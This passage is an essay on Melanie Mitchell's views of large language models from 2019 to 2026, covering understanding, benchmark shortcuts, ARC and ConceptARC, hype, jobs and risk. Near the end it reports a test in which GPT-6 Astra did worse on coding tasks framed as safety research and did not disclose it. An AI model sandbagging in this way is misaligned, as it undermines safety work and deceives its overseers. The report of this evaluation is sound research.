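Around the time of the debate, Mitchell's teacher, Douglas Hofstadter, was moving toward the opposite view. In a podcast interview released in the summer of 2023, he said that progress in language models had upset some of his deepest beliefs. He had long assumed that machines with human-level minds were very far off. Now he thought that they might soon eclipse people and become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches, and he said he thought about this every day. At Google he had feared that superficial tricks might be enough, but by 2023 he was no longer sure that they were only tricks.

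Mitchell had already explained in an earlier interview why she didn't share Hofstadter's fears. She traced them to the books of Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that exponential progress will soon produce machines far more intelligent than people. Hofstadter had worried enough to organise conferences on the subject, and did not want it to happen in his children's lifetime. Mitchell thought Kurzweil's argument was about hardware, which had improved exponentially, while software and our understanding of intelligence had not. She said that language models clearly disturbed Hofstadter, and that like many people he was not sure what to think of them. She found their behaviour amazing at least some of the time, and thought nobody had good intuitions about statistical models of that size.

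This reply had weakened by 2023. If Bengio was right that recent progress came mostly from more computing power and data, better hardware had produced new abilities without any new theory of the mind. Hofstadter's change of mind carries some weight, though it isn't proof, because he had spent his career on the view that intelligence is deep and hard to copy and had good reason to resist the evidence.

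### Do language models understand?

In 2021 Mitchell had told Harris that she was surprised by how coherent GPT-3's text was. But she thought it worked by statistical association, as a phone's speech recognition does, and had no rich internal model of the world. It could "spout complete and total nonsense" that no child would say. She did not believe more scaling would produce a general intelligence, even if the result memorised all of human language and sounded very convincing. Harris mentioned that GPT-3 could add some three-digit numbers it had probably never seen. She said whether this counted as reasoning depended on your goal. An unreliable ability might be good enough for a product if a person checked its output, but general intelligence would have to be more robust.

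In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Mitchell and David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, cite a 2022 survey that asked 480 language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. The researchers split about evenly.

Mitchell and Krakauer set out the cases for and against the view that language models understand language. The case for it is that models converse fluently, pass exams and get better with scale, and that people have no better evidence of understanding in each other. The case against it is that a model trained only on text may know how words go together without knowing what they refer to, much as someone could learn every fact about a foreign food without ever tasting it. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that there may be more than one kind of understanding. Huge statistical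 models may do best on problems that call for vast amounts of recorded knowledge, while people may do best where knowledge is scarce and they have to work out causes.

She took the same position on Machine Learning Street Talk later that year. According to the show notes for the episode, *Prof. Melanie Mitchell 2.0*, she argued that understanding is ill-defined and has many dimensions, so we can't simply say that a system does or doesn't have it. She argued that researchers should instead test particular abilities, with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals.

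This changed how she put the question more than it changed her answer. She had told The Hub in June that language models couldn't have the kind of knowledge people have, because people act on the world from infancy and much of what they learn never gets written down. The newer position is easier to test than the one she gave Harris, "no rich model of the world," because a claim that a model fails a particular task can turn out to be wrong within months.

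### Her case against benchmarks

Mitchell was already criticizing benchmarks in 2019, when she told Carroll that academic AI research was "badly broken in many ways". She said the surest way to get a paper into a top conference was to take a dataset that many others had used and beat their scores, without having to explain why the new system did better. Carroll joked that researchers were turning into deep learning networks, and she agreed that they were "being optimized according to these benchmarks", with grants and recognition as the reward. When he asked whether science had always been like that, she conceded that it might have been.

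By 2023 Mitchell also questioned what the scores mean. A test made for people depends on which skills people usually have together. Someone who passes a law exam can usually also read a contract and follow a client's story, so the exam doesn't need to test those skills. A machine may pass without them, because its training data included the questions or because it used one of the shortcuts she had warned about in 2021. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a language model had to pick the statement that supported an argument. The model did almost as well as people, but other researchers found that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they removed these clues, its score fell to the level of guessing.

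She also wanted researchers to publish results question by question, since an average doesn't show which questions a system gets wrong. Reported scores can also be unreliable. During the interview, for example, Scarfe recalled that GPT-4 had scored about 60% on an abstraction test called ARC. MLST corrected this in its show notes, writing that an older model had scored about 10% and that members of the podcast's forum could not reproduce even that result.

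### ARC and ConceptARC

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured cells. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles resemble Mitchell's letter strings but use pictures instead of letters, and they require almost no outside knowledge.

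She thought ARC's puzzles were so varied that solving one was weak evidence that the solver had grasped the idea behind it. She therefore built ConceptARC (2023) with Arseny Moskvichev and Victor Odouard. It tests each of 16 simple concepts with a group of related puzzles. One of the concepts is "same and different". In 2019 she had told Carroll that deep networks could not recognise sameness even in its simplest form.

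Here is a made-up puzzle of the kind that belongs in the "inside and outside" group:

| | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | A red frame with a blue cell inside it and a green cell outside | One blue cell |
| Example 2 | A yellow frame with a grey cell inside it and a pink cell outside | One grey cell |
| Test | A green frame with an orange cell inside it and two blue cells outside | ? |

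The answer is one orange cell, because the rule is to keep whatever is inside the frame. But if both examples have the frame in the middle of the grid, "keep the cell nearest the middle" works too, and a solver using that rule will look as if it understands "inside". Another puzzle in the group might put the frame in a corner, or ask how many cells are inside it. Someone who understands the concept will solve all of these, but a solver using a shortcut will start to fail.

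People got about 91% of the ConceptARC puzzles right. The best program from an earlier ARC competition, written for such puzzles, solved about half, and GPT-4 did much worse. GPT-4 reached 33% with fuller instructions in a follow-up by Mitchell, Alessandro Palmarini and Moskvichev, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V on Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023). In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had scored 75.7% on ARC, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Mitchell responded within days with a post called "Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?"

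In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked o3 and other models to solve ConceptARC puzzles and state the rule for each in words. When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy. But the models' rules captured the intended concept much less often than people's did, and often described a surface pattern that happened to work. For example, a model that reads colours as numbers can use the order of the numbers, which has no meaning in a picture. When the models received the grids as images, their accuracy dropped sharply, though they often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it.

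A score alone can therefore overstate or understate a model's ability, which supports what Mitchell had been saying about benchmarks since 2019. The study is weaker evidence about how the models think, because the rule a model writes down may not be the one it used to fill in the grid. Scores have also kept rising. Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and the leading models at first scored in the low single digits. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85%. If shortcuts explain results like these, they work on many new puzzles, which makes them harder to distinguish from abstraction.

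Mitchell has become less keen on at least one such test. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Riley (2026) introduces his March 2026 conversation with her by mentioning "an AI test we both used to like (and now have mixed feelings about)". The introduction doesn't name the test, but ARC would fit. Mitchell told him that dealing with novelty requires analogy and one or more models of the world, and that she did not think language models had that capacity yet.

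## AI's abilities and hype in the interviews of 2021 to 2026

The mathematician Steven Strogatz interviewed Mitchell for Quanta Magazine's podcast in April 2021, before ChatGPT came out, and again on 23 July 2026. In the second interview, he read back one of her earlier claims, that machines could not transfer their brilliance from one domain to another, and asked whether it was still true.

### Breakout and the moved paddle

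Strogatz had suggested in The New York Times that programs like AlphaZero, which played chess with what looked like intuition, might go on to do science. In Quanta Magazine's *Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots*, Mitchell disagreed because chess, unlike the real world, has fixed rules and a small number of possible moves. She added that few parents send a child to chess club to produce a professional player. Parents hope the child will learn to think better, but AlphaZero had learned to think better only about chess.

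Her best example was Breakout, a 1970s Atari game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. DeepMind trained a program that played it much better than people do. When other researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, the program could not adapt, though a person could easily have kept playing. Mitchell said this was because the program had never learned what a paddle or a ball is, only patterns of pixels. She used "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn a concept and adapt it to a new situation, which the program lacked.

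In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Strogatz joined two of Mitchell's old sentences and left out that she had been talking about AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Mitchell replied that a program built for one game is very different from a language model trained on everything, and said of language models, "In some sense, they don't have to transfer anything." Researchers ask whether a problem is "in distribution", meaning similar to the training data, or outside it. This is hard to tell for mathematics problems because so much mathematics is online, including Strogatz's own lectures.

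That answer is fair for textbook exercises but works less well for an open problem, whose solution was not in any textbook or lecture. It also makes her earlier claim hard to test, because no result could count against it if every failure shows a lack of transfer and every success shows how much the model had already seen.

In *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell gives a better version of the complaint. She describes models that are excellent at some problems and fail surprisingly at similar ones, whereas a person's skill at one thing often predicts skill at related things. This version keeps what was right about the Breakout example without claiming that abilities never carry over. It can also be tested by taking a problem the model can solve, changing something that shouldn't matter, and checking whether the model still solves it.

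After a 2023 paper reported that GPT-3 roughly matched or beat people at analogies, Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested GPT models on letter puzzles with made-up alphabets. Some alphabets swapped the positions of letters, and others replaced letters with symbols such as %. If the alphabet runs A, C, B, D, then the letter after A is C. People solved the new puzzles about as well as the old ones, but the GPT models, which are now several generations old, did substantially worse.

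### Mathematics

Paul Erdős's unit distance problem prompted Strogatz's question. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. With four points the answer is five, from two equilateral triangles that share a side. The hard part is working out how this maximum grows as the number of points increases. Shortly before the interview, an AI had solved the problem by joining two parts of mathematics that nobody had really tried to combine.

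Strogatz said mathematicians would regard such a connection as an aesthetic high point if a person had made it. But he wondered whether a machine that knows everything might try many connections and occasionally get lucky. Mitchell said bringing two unexpected things together and getting something that works is creative. It reminded her of a program Douglas Lenat wrote before his work on Cyc, which combined mathematical ideas by the hundred. Most of the results were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. She wanted to know how many wrong paths the new system had tried and how it recognised the right one.

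When Strogatz asked Mitchell what had surprised her most since 2021, she said that training on human language and images had been enough to get AI this far. "I never would've dreamed it," she said. In 2019 she had told Carroll that no machine had concepts like ours that would let it do science in any meaningful way. Carroll had just described an attempt to build AI physicists, which he called very fancy curve fitting, so her remark was a reasonable description of the machines of 2019, but it was a poor basis for predicting the next seven years.

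The mathematics has gone much further since July 2026:

- In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.
- In October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and they simplified and strengthened it.
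- Later that month OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium problem.
- In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that fluid speeds can become infinite with no outside force at all. The same month brought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also with AI.

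These results answer part of Mitchell's question about Lenat's program. A person had to sort that program's output, but software can check a formal proof line by line, without a person judging whether it is right. Her 2019 doubt remains about whether a machine can tell which questions are worth asking, since people had posed all of these problems. Strogatz made the same distinction between solving problems and building new theories.

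Mitchell also mentioned a book by George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez, who argue that mathematical ideas come from metaphors and that having a body is an important part of understanding them. That may be how people came by the ideas, but machines without bodies have now used them to settle questions that people could not, so using them well can't require a body.

Mitchell's view of embodiment has softened. In 2019 she leaned towards thinking human-like intelligence needs a body. In March 2026 she told Riley she was "agnostic" about whether intelligence needs one, though she thought a body makes learning more efficient. The efficiency argument is still a good one because, as she told Jessica Nordell in *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI* (2025), language models train on roughly 5,000 times as many words as a child encounters by age ten.

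Mitchell told Nordell she expected scientific progress to come from people and machines working together, and that machines alone would yield little new understanding. The work of Alman and Vassilevska Williams fits this prediction well. Mitchell also told Strogatz about a conference panel on how AI would transform weather prediction, genetics and cosmology. When she asked whether any of this would help people understand the world, the panellists asked why they should care.

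### The comparison with Deep Blue

Strogatz thought pure mathematics might soon be over as a human activity. Mitchell asked what that would mean for other fields. She wondered whether machines were on their way to taking over everything, or whether this was like 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and the victory led to little outside chess. She leaned towards the second. She said that even physics is full of questions that nobody has formulated well and that no proof could settle.

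Results from biology and medicine in the autumn of 2026 count against the comparison. In November OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job usually done by specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, some of the designs appeared to bind to each of five targets, though specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

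In October, Microsoft published a study in Science in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

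The comparison, like Dreyfus's monkey, fits a chess program better than a general-purpose model. None of this shows that the models are good at biology because they are good at mathematics, but they are good at both, and that matters more to a biologist than why.

Mitchell's argument about proof was stronger. According to UA.News, only about 11% of the protein designs bound to their targets, and identifying those required laboratory tests. The medical cases had known answers, unlike the cases doctors see in practice. Progress should be slower where checking an answer is slow or expensive, and her caution still makes sense there.

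### Hype, jobs and tasks

In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public discussion at Princeton on 27 March 2025, Mitchell asked the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan about Bill Gates's prediction that AI would replace doctors and teachers within a decade. Narayanan thought such forecasts usually go wrong in the same way. A researcher picks a benchmark that captures a tiny part of a job, sees scores rise quickly, assumes the trend will continue and concludes that the job will be gone in three years, without considering the hundred other things the job involves.

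Mitchell said the same thing had happened in the 1980s with expert systems. Engineers interviewed doctors and other professionals and tried to turn their knowledge into rules. The effort ran into the same trouble as Cyc, because experts can't put much of what they know into words. The parallel with today is only partial, since nobody has to write rules for a language model.

She also thought the mood resembled the run-up to earlier AI winters, with huge investment and little profit. She said companies such as OpenAI were then spending more to run their products than users paid for them. The demand has since proved real. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But the company made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, so profitability is still an open question.

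By 2026 she was using the phrase "tyranny of tasks", which she had heard from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, for the mistake Narayanan described. She said AI researchers divide the world into tasks such as summarising an article or answering exam questions, and people then assume that a machine that can do the tasks can do the job. Her example was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, which Narayanan had also used at Princeton. As she remembered it, Hinton said AI would take their jobs within five years and that nobody should train for the work. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, even though AI systems beat doctors on benchmarks for reading scans.

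Strogatz asked what would be left for the radiologist if machines became really good at reading scans. Mitchell said his own job might change quite a bit, as jobs did when personal computers arrived. This is a bigger concession than it sounds, because an employer can hire fewer people even if a machine does only half the tasks, with the remaining staff sharing the rest. The radiologists show that this need not happen, but they are only one profession.

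The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring real work than exam scores do. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

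AI's success on some freelance projects is a problem for anyone who takes comfort from Mitchell's argument, because these projects demand much more than bar exam questions do. But the best system still fell short on well over half the projects, and the client had already decided what needed doing, which is the difficult part of many jobs.

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and the results support Mitchell more clearly. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. As Mitchell says of benchmarks, two models can have the same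 score and differ a lot in usefulness.

Epoch is a single employer with demanding work, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Mitchell's distinction between tasks and jobs is sound, but it gives no indication of how long the gap will last. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year suggests the gap is closing quickly for some kinds of work.

### Six principles for testing a machine

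Mitchell's remedy for hype is better experiments. She set it out in December 2025 in *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, a keynote at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. As on Machine Learning Street Talk, she urged AI researchers to borrow the methods that psychologists use on babies and animals. Computer scientists rarely learn them: she told Strogatz that nobody had ever offered her a course in experimental methodology. She wrote up the talk as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which gives six principles:

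1. Watch out for your own habit of seeing human qualities in things. A monkey that seems to be smiling is terrified.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments that could prove it wrong.
3. Vary the test questions, to see whether the ability survives small changes.
4. Be curious about how the system gets its answers.
5. Separate performance from competence. A student who has memorised a solution performs well without understanding it, and a student who freezes in the exam does the reverse.
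6. Study the errors, and publish results that disappoint you.

Mitchell's main illustration of the need for controls is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s. If someone asked him for 14 plus 12, he tapped his hoof 26 times. A panel investigated him in 1904 and concluded that his abilities were genuine, partly because he could perform without his trainer. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions and found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been stopping when people's faces changed slightly at the right number, a signal that Pfungst could not hide even when he tried.

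Her AI example is a system that did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers, though she named neither the system nor the study. As a control, researchers asked the same questions without the diagrams. The system could still answer them by using cues in the wording, the kind of shortcut she had warned about in 2021. A hypothetical example is a question asking whether treated or untreated patients improved more, which anyone who has read a few medical papers can guess without looking at the graph.

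A dispute in autumn 2026 shows why such controls also matter for bigger claims. Anthropic said about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

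Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them. Applying Pfungst's control, by repeating the search with people who don't know what there is to find, would help here.

Good controls take time, though. Mitchell describes a 2007 experiment in which infants watched a puppet struggle up a hill. A second puppet helped it up and a third pushed it down. Afterward, nearly all the infants reached for the helper. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When it bounced in both scenes, the infants chose each puppet about equally often. The original researchers replied in 2015 with new experiments. In 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant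 preference for the helper.

That took 17 years, and nobody will be using today's models in 17 years. Mitchell complains that people dismiss critical results because AI is improving so fast, and says this makes science difficult. She is right that a forecast of better models doesn't refute a test result. But results from GPT-3 are weak evidence about a model from 2026 unless someone repeats the test on the newer model, which is much quicker than finding several hundred more babies.

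### Risk, with no new date

Mitchell's view of existential risk has not changed much. She told Nordell in June 2025 that she was "not super worried" and that the arguments for it rest on "a house of cards of assumptions". One of these assumptions, which also appears in Bengio's argument, is that a machine would protect itself in order to reach its goal. Mitchell said no human pursues a goal by any means necessary, because people live in a society and a culture. She also cited the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who says that AI researchers who worry about AI are really worrying about capitalism.

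Chiang may be right about where the worry comes from, but its origin doesn't show that it is mistaken. Some companies do pursue profit by any means, and people build AI systems inside them. Mitchell still worried more about nearer-term harms, as she had in 2019.

In March 2026 she told Riley how frustrating it was to hear famous people describe AI systems as sentient, devious and scheming, and to see politicians make policy on that basis. Her objection to those words follows from her first principle. The behaviour they describe can be worrying whatever it is called, and researchers can measure it in the way she recommends. In November, for example, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, and it did not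 disclose that it was doing worse work.

In 2019 Mitchell had put human-level AI a hundred years or more away. She gave neither Nordell nor Strogatz a new date. She told Riley that people disagree sharply about timelines and about whether scaling will be enough, and took this as a sign of how uncertain things are. When Strogatz asked whether she would be drawn to the field if she were starting out today, she said she would be worried. Her son was doing a doctorate in machine learning and was nervous that AI would soon do all the research in the field and improve itself, leaving no role for people. Mitchell said she didn't know whether she would think the same at his age.
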